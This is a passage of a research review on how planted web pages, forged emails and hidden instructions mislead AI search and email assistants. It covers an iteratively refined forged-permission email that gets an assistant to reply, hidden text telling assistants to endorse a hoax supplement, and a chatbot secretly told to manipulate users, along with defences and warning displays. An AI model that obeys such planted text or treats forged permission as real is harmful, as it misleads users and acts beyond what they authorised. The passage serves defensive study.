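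Provenance tagging is the team's own proposal. When the agent searches for a named concept, the application checks how many of the sites it has already read mention that concept. If only one does, it tags the search results and instructs the model not to let them determine its conclusion. For example, every page found by searching for "Transient Load Stability Index" will mention the index, so these pages are not evidence that it matters.

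The tagging prevented 8 of the 32 attacks that succeeded without it and did not harm the reports from runs without an attack. But it took effect in only about a fifth of the attacked runs. Often the agent's first searches had already returned the attacker's other pages, so the agent didn't need to look for them. The attacker could also get around tagging by publishing the buying guide on two sites, because tagging counts sites and one person can own several. That version of the attack succeeded 18.8% of the time without tagging and 17.5% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

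The rates would probably differ in commercial products, because the agents were simple, one model wrote all the honest pages, and the search engine was far more basic than a commercial one. The experiment still shows that the attack can work and why these defences fail against it.

### Cross-checking that comes too rarely

Perhaps the agent could investigate an unfamiliar product before recommending it, as a careful reader would. Bi and colleagues, whose test with fake brands was described earlier, measured how often agents do this. Agents that had seen a fake brand checked it against an independent page in about 2% of runs with an ordinary prompt and about 17% with a prompt that urged caution.

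More checking didn't protect against more convincing planted evidence. With the cautious prompt, 17% of runs included a check, whether the planted page made a bare claim or was full of ratings and certificates. But the share of runs that ended by recommending the fake brand rose from 28.6% with the bare claim to 38.6% with the ratings and certificates.

The detailed results suggest that agents given the cautious prompt rarely reconsidered, but usually corrected themselves when they did. This differs from the abstract's claim that such prompts rarely turn checking into correction. Agents with the cautious prompt first accepted the fake brand and then checked it in only 23 runs, and they dropped it in 17 of those. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, and one of the ten agents was excluded because it didn't reveal enough of its reasoning.

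The prompt's effect depended heavily on the model. It reduced recommendations of the brand with the most convincing evidence from 35.9% to 18.8% for Kimi-K3, but only from 46.8% to 42.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also made all ten agents' answers slightly less useful and increased the amount of text they processed by about a quarter. A cautious prompt is worth using despite these drawbacks, but it guarantees nothing because the model may not follow it.

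### Can anyone eliminate injection?

The security researcher David C, quoted at the start, doubts that anyone will fully prevent prompt injection, because models don't separate instructions from data. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give a reason for doubt that would apply even to a model that separated them perfectly. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. Even if the agent understands that the approval is the sender's claim, the right action depends on whether the claim is true.

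Their argument compares two possible situations. In the first, the head of department really did approve the refund. In the second, an attacker has written exactly the same email, and nothing the agent can check reveals the difference. The agent has the same information both times, so it must pay the refund with the same probability *p*. The attack then succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent wrongly refuses a genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to

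*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

A developer can reduce one only by increasing the other.

An experiment with an email assistant shows how an attacker can exploit this. The user had asked the assistant only to read emails. An attacking model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply, and revised them up to 15 times in each of three attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed a plain claim of permission to the sender, but treated the forged message as the user's instruction. The best of these emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

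One strong reply is that the agent may be able to check whether the message is genuine. A program could search the user's sent mail for the forged message. FIDES wouldn't need this check, because it treats text inside a stranger's email as untrusted, whoever's name is on it, and a strict policy would stop an untrusted message from triggering a reply. The 96.7% therefore comes from an assistant protected only by the model's judgement. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that signatures, official records or a question to the user can settle many cases, and that their proof doesn't show that two indistinguishable situations will always exist. But they argue that each kind of check covers only some claims, and that an attacker can choose claims it doesn't cover. The strict policy also stops the assistant from acting on genuine approvals that arrive by email.

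Another reply is that an imperfect defence can still be worth having. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own results provide some evidence for this. In a test without an attacker, a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and another that required writing to an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases, but never did so when the user stated that such messages needed approval. The same rule reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

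The pessimistic argument is weaker for claims that a program can check. A bank can confirm that an account belongs to a named company, so developers can make payments quite safe if they accept some refusals. But no database can confirm that a supplement works or that three reviewers have never met. If ten pages look the same whether honest customers or a single promoter wrote them, the assistant will give the same answer in both cases.

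An assistant can word an answer so that it is true whether or not its source is right, an option it doesn't have when making a payment. Claude Sonnet 5 did this for a while by attributing the tour operator's claims to the operator.

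## Which ways of showing sources help readers judge?

A model can show readers where a claim came from by attributing it in the text, as Claude Sonnet 5 briefly did. The application can also use its display, for example with a list of links, a card beside each sentence or a coloured mark on a doubtful figure. Readers rarely check citations unprompted, so the question is whether a better display makes them more careful where care is needed.

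A display helps readers judge if they accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. One measure of this is the difference

Pr[accept | right answer] − Pr[accept | wrong answer]

Suppose readers accept 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and a warning reduces these figures to 50% and 40%. Readers have become more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the difference is still 10 points. Of the experiments below, only the one on coloured highlighting compared displays on both right and wrong answers.

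### Where the sources appear

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people in the US to research a political question with an AI assistant and write a short essay about it. The questions concerned universal health care, rules for social media and the editing of genes that children inherit. One group saw no sources, and the others saw the same kind of source cards in one of four displays:

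- a collapsible list, which opens when the reader clicks a button
- a hover card, which appears when the reader moves the mouse over a citation
- a footer, with all the cards visible below each reply
- a sidebar, with each card level with the sentence that cites it.

*Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison of the four displays with 372 people. This time, everyone first watched a video on how to inspect the sources and had to cite at least four of them. The table gives averages per person.

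| Display | Mouse over a card, 2025 | Mouse over a card, 2026 | Time reading opened sources, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | 5.2 times | 6.2 times | 23 seconds |
| Footer | 26.7 times | 26.0 times | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | 24.0 times | 33.1 times | 52 seconds |

People can easily move the mouse over an always-visible card on the way to something else, without reading it. In the first study, most people never opened a source. The average number of clicks was highest for the collapsible list, at 0.85, and lowest for the hover card, at 0.32. People with the collapsible list also read the most in the second study, although their sources were hidden at first. He and Liu suggest that people who choose to open a list are more committed to reading it. The times varied widely, so a few keen readers probably account for much of the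 69 seconds.

These times amount to only 4 to 13 seconds of reading per cited source, since participants cited about 5.5 sources each in their essays. The display had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the assistant or how transparent they found it.

The sidebar did seem to affect what people thought about the subject. In the first study, people who saw it reported learning less than those who saw no sources, unless the assistant cited a lot of pages. In He and Liu's statistical model, the sidebar's effect on reported learning with *n* citations is

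−1.93 + 0.08*n*

which is zero at about 24 citations, negative below that and positive above it. People rated their own knowledge, so a lower rating could also mean that the cards had made them aware of how much they didn't know.

Participants' agreement with the claims about their topic also rose more in the sidebar group than in the group without sources. He and Liu infer that citations that stay on the screen may make an answer more persuasive. If so, the sidebar would also make an answer based on planted pages more persuasive. But this was one of nine outcomes, it passed only the loosest of the study's significance thresholds, and the other three displays had no such effect. The researchers didn't plant any false answers, so the extra agreement may have been justified.

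In the second study, an LLM scored the essays for critical thinking. Overall scores were higher with the sidebar than with the collapsible list when participants saw more than about 18 citations (the sidebar's effect was −0.36 + 0.02*n*, where *n* is the number of citations seen). The average participant saw about 26, so the sidebar had a slight advantage in a typical session. After a spell of writing, sidebar users next looked at a source 52% of the time, compared with 32% for users of the collapsible list.

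This is the best result for any of the four displays, but a high score doesn't show that a reader can spot a bad source. An essay that skilfully combined three pages by the same promoter could still score well on combining sources.

### Evidence for each claim

A source card leaves the reader to work out which part of the page supports which part of the answer. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a display that does this automatically by splitting an answer into separate claims and linking each one to a matching claim in the source documents, with the evidence for it. It also lists in red relevant claims from the sources that the answer left out, which few other displays show.

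Twenty-six NASA researchers tested PaperTrail. Each improved two drafts of about 300 words that an LLM had written about four papers on Mars missions, using PaperTrail for one draft and a more ordinary display for the other. Both displays showed the exact passage behind a sentence when the researcher clicked on it, so the test measured only what PaperTrail's claim-by-claim matching added.

Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 3.68 with PaperTrail. To find out whether this changed what people did, Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated how much of each draft survived. Leaving out very common words, their measure is

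reliance = 1 − (number of word changes) / (length of the longer version)

Someone who changes nothing in a 100-word draft scores 1, and someone who replaces 25 words scores 0.75. The average score was 0.73 with the ordinary display and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that could be due to chance. People who trusted the model more also kept more of its text with the ordinary display (correlation 0.57), but trust and editing were almost unrelated with PaperTrail (0.06).

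Lack of time probably explains part of this. The researchers had about 20 minutes for each draft, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the researchers mentioned the time limit. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another didn't believe everything the assistant wrote but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". People in the earlier security experiment similarly followed a chatbot's advice despite doubting it.

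Evidence for each claim may still help, despite this result. Nobody had put known errors in the drafts, so it is unclear how much editing they needed. The measure also counts changed words rather than corrected mistakes, and correcting a false number may change only one word. With 26 people, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Another 12 people finished the study but were left out of the results, some because the system was too slow for them to use properly.

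A faster version might therefore do better, but it would also have to be simpler. Participants rated PaperTrail less usable than the ordinary display (4.48 against 5.05), and one called it "cluttered" on a small laptop screen.

PaperTrail also treats the source documents as correct, so it would count claims from a planted document as good evidence. If the model had sensibly left a planted claim out of its answer, PaperTrail could list that claim in red as an omission and prompt the user to add it.

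### Marking doubtful figures

An application can point out the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong instead of giving readers more to inspect. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking participants to choose the vehicle with more cargo space for its length, so each question had a correct answer.

Their first experiment compared an AI search tool with an ordinary search engine. On four routine questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the AI group took roughly half as long. On the fifth question, the AI tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of the AI group chose the right car, compared with 93% of the search group. Yet the two groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

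The mistake came from the AI tool, so people with a list of links never had a chance to notice it. If the false figure had been on a web page, both groups might have believed it.

In the second experiment, all 120 recruits used an AI tool. One group saw a number marked in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less when writing it. A second group also saw all the other numbers marked in green. The third group saw plain text. The last question was again one the tool tended to get wrong.

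| Display | Right choice on the hard question |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red marks only | 53% |
| Red and green marks | 58% |

Accuracy on the two routine questions was high in all three groups, so the marks helped people reject a wrong answer without making them reject right ones. Neither the source cards nor PaperTrail has been shown to do this.

Most of the gain came from people asking the tool again. Among those who saw marks and began by asking for the complete comparison, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question after a wrong answer, compared with 5 of 24 after a right one. Of 19 similar people who saw plain text, only 2 followed up in either case. Everyone saw the same wrong figure, which was suspiciously small for such a large car, but few people acted on that clue without the red mark.

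The conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first search on the hard question. Its mistakes therefore tended to be made with low confidence, and a second search would usually correct them. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw the marks chose the wrong car. Outside the experiment, a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and asking again may produce the same error.

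*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, also concludes that highlighting helps people detect errors. It cites a study of programming tools by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighting the code a programmer would probably want to change worked better than highlighting based on the model's own probability. The choice of what to highlight therefore matters as well as the colour.

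It matters even more for planted text. Suppose a manufacturer claims on its web page that a jug removes 99% of lead. A model with that page in its input will give "99" a very high probability because it is copying the number, so the figure would be green. The mark shows how probable the model rates each word given everything in its input, including any planted text. A mark based on who could have written the page would be more relevant, but Spatharioti and colleagues tested only marks based on the model's probability.

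### Naming the manipulation

The largest effect in these studies came from a display that told people directly that they were being manipulated. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on everyday subjects. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful aim, such as taking high risks with their money. The manipulation therefore came from the chatbot, whereas in an attack through untrusted content it comes from whoever wrote the page or email.

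About half the participants used a display called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice appeared in the middle of the screen warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small tags under its replies showed the kind of pressure it was using (emotional, cognitive or social). Participants who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its hidden aim.

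Participants rated the truth of a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. People who saw the warnings also rated the advice as more biased. Their intention to follow it fell by about half a standard deviation, and their trust in the chatbot's good intentions fell by 0.84 standard deviations.

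Two features of the experiment make it hard to apply to web pages. The first is that the labels came from the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the chatbot chose its tactic and its hidden aim, and DISARM displayed them. Someone who plants a false review won't supply such a plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but abandoned the attempt. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the researchers agreed with each other at 0.35 to 0.49, but an LLM agreed with them at no more than 0.11.

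The other is that every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative. A reader who distrusted everything would have done as well as one with good judgement. To tell these two readers apart, the experiment would have needed an honest chatbot and some false warnings about it.

People who got the warnings also rarely asked for evidence. Of the 1,927 messages that participants in the DISARM group sent, 21 asked for sources or proof, and about 40% offered no resistance.

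An earlier version of the display had a permanent panel beside the conversation that listed every tactic so far. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who tried it and found that few used the panel and some felt overwhelmed by it. The interviewees preferred the small tags attached to each reply, with further detail available on request. The researchers replaced the panel with a summary that stays closed until the reader opens it.

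### What products show

The notices in current products are much less specific than DISARM's. Three examples mentioned earlier differ mainly in when they appear.

OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label can help users decide whether to turn on a ChatGPT feature, but it can't help them decide which answers to doubt because it is the same for every answer the feature produces.

Google's yellow banner is more specific, and a reader who sees it has good reason to distrust the document Gemini was reading. But it appears only when Google's defences recognise a malicious instruction. A fake review that contains no instruction would not trigger it, so a missing banner is not evidence that the content is honest.

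Of the three, ChatGPT's message that a link is "not verified" is the most clearly connected to a choice, because it appears just before the user decides whether to open the link. But it warns about leaks, not about whether the page is accurate.

A restricted mode turns off some features, such as outside images, connected accounts or live browsing, so it doesn't rely on the reader noticing anything. This limits the damage a planted command can do, but it does little to prevent false claims if the assistant can still read pages by strangers. Searching only a short list of chosen sites would reduce the number of people who could influence the answer, but it would also leave out useful pages.

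None of the experiments above tested these notices on readers, so they don't show whether people see, understand or act on the notices. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from earlier research cited by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, in which simple, permanent disclaimers could reduce overreliance. Marks on individual words also reduced it in that research, but they often took up readers' time and didn't reliably help people rely on the right answers.

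### One answer in two displays

In an invented example, someone asks which filter jug to buy to remove lead from tap water. The assistant replies that boiling doesn't remove lead, that some filter jugs do, and that the ClearJug removes the most. The first display puts five links under this answer: a health agency, a water company, the ClearJug website, a review site and a forum. They look like different kinds of sources that all support the answer.

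The second display uses the same five pages:

| Claim | Exact passage | Who can write there | Separate sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling doesn't remove lead. | "Boiling water will not remove lead." | Health agency's staff | Two; the water company gives its own test results |
| Some filter jugs remove lead. | "Certain jugs reduce lead as well as chlorine." | Water company's staff | One |
| The ClearJug removes the most lead. | "No other jug removes more lead." | The manufacturer | One; the review and the forum post repeat this sentence |

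The reader can now see that three of the five links lead back to the manufacturer, and that all three support the only claim that someone would profit from.

Researchers have tested parts of this display but not the whole. He and Liu tested where to place source cards, which included a short extract from each page. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested matching evidence to separate claims, which lowered trust but didn't change editing. They didn't test the effect of showing the exact passage, because both of their displays showed it. None of these studies measured whether seeing a passage helps people reject a planted claim. It may not, since the planted page will contain a passage that agrees with the answer.

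The last two columns are only proposals for readers, since the display experiments included neither idea. Mochizuki and colleagues' ratings of how easily outsiders can add text to a website could supply the third column. Luo and colleagues' provenance tagging, which counts the sites that mention a concept, is a simple method similar to the fourth, but it informs a model rather than a person.

The fourth column is also the hardest to fill in correctly. Software can find copied sentences and follow citations, but it can't detect that one promoter paid for two differently worded reviews. The display should never describe sources as independent just because the software found no connection. In the earlier password-manager example, a mild suspicion that one promoter had arranged all three reviews cut their weight as evidence to about a tenth. The label "No shared origin found" would be more accurate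 than "3 independent sources", which would encourage the reader to ignore that suspicion.

A long report can't have a row like this for every sentence. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing simple links for straightforward questions and the full evidence for complex or controversial ones. In the jug example, only the third row would need to be open at first, because the purchase depends on it.

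### Warning fatigue and false reassurance

People stop noticing warnings that appear too often. The problem is worst when most of the warnings are false, which can happen even with a fairly good detector if misleading answers are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 out of 10,000 answers are misleading, and that a warning appears on 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. That would produce 80 justified warnings and 990 false ones, so only about 7% of warnings would be right, and a sensible reader would soon ignore them.

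If the false alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, there would be 99 false warnings, and a warning would be right 45% of the time. The designs above also rely mainly on giving fewer warnings. DISARM interrupts readers only once, then lets them read or ignore the tags. PaperTrail flags a piece of evidence only when it differs greatly from the sources, partly to avoid tiring its users, but such a system misses smaller differences. Both experiments lasted a single session, so they don't show how people would react to the hundredth warning.

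The opposite danger is that readers assume an answer without a warning is safe. In the example, 20 of the 8,930 answers without a warning are misleading, or 0.2%, compared with 1% of all answers. So the lack of a warning is a good reason to worry less, provided the detector catches 80% of the misleading answers.

Someone who plants text can rewrite it until the warning disappears. If the detector then catches only 5 of the 100 misleading answers and still gives 990 false alarms, 95 of the 9,005 answers without a warning are misleading. That is 1.05%, slightly more than if there were no warnings at all. In general, if *s* is the share of misleading answers that get a warning and *f* is the share of sound answers that get one, the lack of a warning is reassuring only when

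*s* > *f*

A developer can measure *s* for ordinary mistakes, but not for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Marking only the doubtful statements is one way to reduce false reassurance. In the experiment with cars, red marks alone worked almost as well as red and green together, so leaving out the green may make little difference. Li and Aral found that people trusted answers less when they were marked this way, which is a drawback if the answers are good but a sensible precaution when attackers can get a green mark.

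Smith and colleagues also caution that a manipulation warning shown while the conversation continues may imply that it is safe to carry on. For more serious cases, they recommend stronger responses, up to advising the person to leave the conversation and consult a source other than AI. For instance, if an assistant found that every page recommending a medicine came from the company selling it, it could leave out the recommendation and tell the reader to ask a pharmacist.

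## Do models warn readers about doubtful sources, and should they?

A model can also warn readers in the answer itself, for instance by writing that it found only one page on a subject. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, measured how often three assistants do this in data voids, topics with few reliable pages. In their opening example, a parent asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. Ulvexa is a hoax, and the only pages about it come from someone who wants people to buy it.

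### One page can be enough

Guerra and colleagues published pages on the live web, whereas researchers in most of the experiments described earlier altered search results or gave the planted text directly to the model. They made up 56 harmless false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and used ChatGPT to help write a page for each. Some pages linked a claim to a recent event; one gave a made-up explanation of why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. Other pages defined an invented term, gave an old word a new meaning, renamed a familiar idea or described a conspiracy.

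After 25 days, the team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each of the 56 claims in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 responses. The planted content appeared in 156 of them (31%). Of these, 144 used the content and linked to the page, five used it without a link, and seven only listed the page among their sources.

The type of website made the biggest difference:

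| Website | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over six years old, already known to search engines | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New, submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the 15 pages in the last row, the overall rate is 42.3%.

Averaged over all the pages, the three models were close, at 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others. Guerra and colleagues conclude that users can't reliably protect themselves by switching models. But the models differed widely depending on the type of website. For the same 20 pages on the older website, the planted content appeared in 47 of Gemini's 60 responses and 23 of ChatGPT's, while on the new websites it appeared more often in ChatGPT's. Readers can't use these differences to choose a safer model, because they don't know what kind of website a promoter will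 use.

Other models may differ more, as they did in Chen and colleagues' test, which counted only recommendations. Guerra and colleagues instead counted any appearance of the planted content, even in a sentence that cast doubt on it.

The 31% comes from questions that included the promoter's claim or term, so it isn't the chance that an ordinary answer contains planted text either. The researchers assumed that a forum post or a news story had already made the user curious. They didn't test broader questions, such as which supplements are safe for children.

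ChatGPT answered 23 of the neutral questions before the pages were published. It denied the claim in 17 answers and related it to real concepts in the other six, three of which included unsupported statements. So ChatGPT usually detected the lack of evidence. A single page by an unknown author adds almost no evidence, but it was sometimes enough to change the answer.

### How often a warning appeared

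Forty of the 149 responses that used or cited the planted content (26.8%) included some kind of warning. Guerra and colleagues counted any expression of doubt near the source, even a remark that it was "not an official source", so the share with a clear warning is probably lower. Gemini gave a warning in 18% of its responses that used or cited the content, Sonar Pro in 31% and ChatGPT in 33%. Warnings were less common than average when the page gave an existing word a new meaning, perhaps because the models recognised the word.

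The user's tone affected the warnings more than it affected the appearance of the planted content. The last column of this table combines the two effects, using the paper's counts:

| Tone of the question | Planted content appeared | Warning, if used or cited | Used or cited with no warning, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.0% | 16.0% | 25.0% |
| Excited | 33.9% | 25.5% | 24.4% |
| Sceptical | 28.0% | 40.9% | 15.5% |

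The chance of getting planted content without a warning fell from 25.0% with a neutral question to 15.5% with a sceptical one. This is more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that scepticism helps only weakly. But the paper doesn't test this combined figure, which comes from just 42 responses to neutral questions and 26 to sceptical ones.

Tone had no statistically significant effect on whether the planted content appeared. That doesn't prove it has no effect, because a study of this size can easily miss a modest one. Guerra and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the results rule out an effect of a given size. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

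odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A 31% chance corresponds to odds of 0.31 / 0.69 = 0.45. Halving those odds would reduce the chance to about 18%, and dividing them by 1.5 would reduce it to about 23%.

A sceptical tone multiplies the odds by an estimated 0.77, compared with the average of the three tones. The paper's margin of error implies a range of about 0.6 to 1.0 for this test, which rules out a halving of the odds. Scepticism might still multiply the odds by 0.67 (1 / 1.5) or slightly less, enough to reduce a 31% risk to about 23%, or it might have no effect.

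Testing more topics would narrow this range, but the researchers had to write and check each one by hand. They also couldn't learn anything about tone from the 15 pages that never appeared, because no wording could have lowered those pages' rate below zero.

Two other kinds of wording seemed to make the planted page's content more likely to appear. It appeared in 39% of responses when the question included more phrases from that page and in 34% when the question asked for newer discussions, compared with 31% for the plain neutral question. The paper gives only the counts for these comparisons, so the smaller difference may be due to chance. Still, a short, sceptical question in the reader's own words is easy to ask and may help.

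Asking the same question again is a poor check. Between the last two daily runs, the result changed for 14–18% of topics, depending on the model. If a second answer lacks the planted content, the search may just have returned different pages that day.

### What OpenAI asks its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, followed by its system messages, developer instructions, user instructions, and guidelines that context can override. Search results, other tool output, and quoted text have "No Authority", so the model should ignore instructions in them unless an instruction with authority tells it otherwise.

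A revision in October 2025 made this less strict. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, models may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. This makes sense when, for example, a user asks an agent to install a program and the agent follows the manual. But the model must then judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and a promoter can try to influence that judgement.

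In a post about this ranking, OpenAI writes that the model should ignore malicious instructions that appear in tool output. A model that ignores them without telling the user complies with the ranking just as well as one that reports them.

Another part of the Model Spec offers some support for telling the user. Its list of ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, such as a wrong medicine dose, includes expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. If a page contains a hidden command to recommend a product, anyone thinking of buying that product would find it useful to know.

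Ranking instructions doesn't help with pages like those in the data-void study, which contain claims but no instructions. A model could rank every instruction correctly and still tell the parent that Ulvexa is safe. OpenAI's August 2026 revision is more relevant because it clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, someone who asks why so many small aircraft at an airshow are red is assuming that many of them are. The data-void study used GPT-5.2, which is older than this revision, so its results don't show whether the new guidance helps. OpenAI also acknowledged in the 2025 version of the Model Spec that its deployed models did not yet fully follow it.

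Tests of resistance to prompt injection don't measure whether a model tells the user about the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's tests show improved resistance to direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives the model a command in the conversation itself. If a test records only whether the model obeyed, a model that silently ignores the command gets the same score as one that tells the user about it.

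In the cases described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reported planted instructions without being asked. ChatGPT mentioned the planted instruction in the Connecticut court motion when 404 Media asked about it, which an unsuspecting user is unlikely to do.

### Four answers to the same parent

Suppose the parent asks about Ulvexa and the search returns a single page, on a website whose owner the assistant can't identify. The page reports a successful safety trial in children. In this version of the example, it also contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to call Ulvexa "paediatrician-approved". The assistant could respond in four ways:

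| Response | What the parent reads |
|---|---|
| Ignore the page silently | "I found no reliable information on whether Ulvexa is safe for children." |
| Ignore the page and say so | The same sentence, followed by "The only page I found contains hidden text telling AI assistants to recommend it, so I didn't rely on it." |
| Answer with a stated doubt | "One website reports that a trial found Ulvexa safe for children. I couldn't identify its owner or find the trial anywhere else." |
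| Refuse | "I can't answer questions about giving supplements to children." |

The first answer is accurate and doesn't repeat the planted claim. But the parent has probably read about Ulvexa already and may now search for it. In a data void, the search is quite likely to return the same page because there is little else to find, and the parent may then think the assistant missed it.

Saying nothing about the hidden line does more harm if the assistant ignores the line but still reports the trial, because the parent then gets a doubtful claim without the best reason to doubt it. An honest researcher has little reason to hide instructions to AI assistants in a report.

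The second answer gives the parent that reason, and it will still be useful if the page turns up in a later search. But this answer depends on the model noticing the hidden line. If the page contained only the made-up trial, the model would have no hidden command to report.

The third answer works even if the model can't tell whether the page is honest, because the sentence about the trial is true either way. But the parent still sees the claim and may act on it despite the doubt, as several of Lit and colleagues' participants did with security advice.

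If the assistant refuses to discuss the subject, it doesn't repeat the claim, but the parent is left with the forum post and the page. The assistant could instead discuss the subject but decline to say whether Ulvexa is safe, explain why, and suggest showing the label to a pharmacist before giving the child any. That would be better than any of the four answers in the table, especially if the assistant also mentioned the hidden text.

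### When to leave the claim out

Whether to repeat a doubtful claim or leave it out depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is false, *u* the chance that the reader acts on it despite the stated doubt, *L* the loss if a reader acts on a false claim, and *V* the value of the claim to the reader if it is true. Repeating it with a doubt is better than leaving it out when

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *p* × *u* × *L*

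The numbers in the next two examples are invented. For Ulvexa, suppose *p* is 0.5, *u* is 0.2, a true answer is worth £20 to the parent, and the harm to a child is equivalent to a loss of £5,000. The left side is £10 and the right side is £500, so the assistant should leave out the claim that Ulvexa is safe.

Suppose someone wants to reset an old thermostat and the only instructions are on an unknown hobbyist's page. If *p* is 0.2, *u* is 0.9, a failed attempt costs £10 and working instructions are worth £30, the left side is £24 and the right side is £1.80, so the assistant should give the instructions and mention that they come from a single page.

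The assistant has to estimate *p*, which is hard when the subject is obscure. In the first example a rough estimate is enough, because leaving the claim out is better unless *p* is below about 2%, and few unknown websites are reliable enough about a child's medicine to justify an estimate that low.

### The cost of crying wolf

Many subjects have only one page because few people care about them. In search results, a village clinic, a rare disease and a newly founded charity can all look like Ulvexa. Guerra and colleagues warn that it may ultimately take human judgement to tell planted falsehoods from niche, minority or new views. An assistant that rejects everything unfamiliar also fails its users, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it rejected a genuine piece of software in an earlier test.

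An assistant can avoid part of this problem by wording the warning carefully. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions for which it finds only a single obscure page each, and promoters planted 100 of those pages (again, invented figures). Saying that it found only one page and couldn't identify the author would be accurate all 1,000 times, while calling every page manipulative would wrongly accuse 900 authors.

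The accurate sentence is less informative, since it applies equally to the clinic and the hoax. But readers still learn from it that the claim is unconfirmed, which a smooth answer with a link would hide. Readers may also have information the assistant lacks. For example, they may know the clinic is real because they have been there.

Even an accurate warning becomes tiresome if it appears in every answer. In March 2026, OpenAI responded to user feedback by updating GPT-5.3 Instant to produce fewer unnecessary "dead ends" and "caveats". The change probably made many answers more pleasant to read. But training a model to drop needless caveats may also remove some useful ones, because both can have the same wording. A company could check for this by comparing how often the model warns readers on questions with good sources and on questions like those in the data-void study.

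Users dislike caveats, so an assistant should include them only for claims that affect a decision. The parent needs to know that the safety claim comes from a single page, but someone who asks what an invented word in a novel means usually doesn't need a warning about the source.

Reports of hidden commands should interrupt users much less often, because few pages contain any. In Khodayari and colleagues' web scan, most phrases that looked like commands were false alarms, so a model that reacted to such phrases alone would regularly and wrongly flag journalists' articles about these attacks. Many real commands are unrelated to the user's question, such as a website owner's demand that AI systems not reuse the text, and the assistant can ignore these without telling the user. It should report a command meant to change the answer or the user's next step.

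### Repeating the planted text

A warning can spread the claim it warns about. The parent already knows the name Ulvexa, so mentioning it again does little harm. But if the parent had asked which supplements are suitable for children, a paragraph about Ulvexa's suspicious marketing would introduce the name. Even a critical mention would help a promoter who mainly wants attention.

The assistant can usually describe the problem without copying the text. If an email contains a false security alert, the assistant can say in its summary that the sender tried to add an alert with a phone number, and leave out the number. A user who needs the exact wording, perhaps to report fraud, can open the original email.

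Leaving out details is also a problem, because the user can't check the accusation against the page. If the assistant gives the page's title and describes where the hidden text is, a determined user can find it. But the assistant shouldn't link to the page if visiting it is dangerous.

### Who wrote the reassurance?

The model writes its warnings and reassurances after reading the planted text, so whoever planted it can influence both. An attacker might hide a command telling the model to say that it has checked the source and found no problems. Current models resist most such commands, but a reader who sees a reassurance can't tell from it whether a hidden command produced it.

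An attacker could make a false answer look balanced without giving the model a command. Most of the pages that Guerra and colleagues published had a short section on limitations or risks, links to reputable organisations and exact statistics, as a careful article would. A model that summarised such a page might repeat its modest cautions along with the false claim. These features of the pages didn't noticeably affect how often the planted content appeared, and the study didn't measure whether they made readers trust it more.

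A sentence such as "no problems found" therefore has the same weakness as the missing warnings discussed in the previous section. Once attackers can make it appear as often for planted pages as it does for honest ones, readers can't use it to tell them apart.

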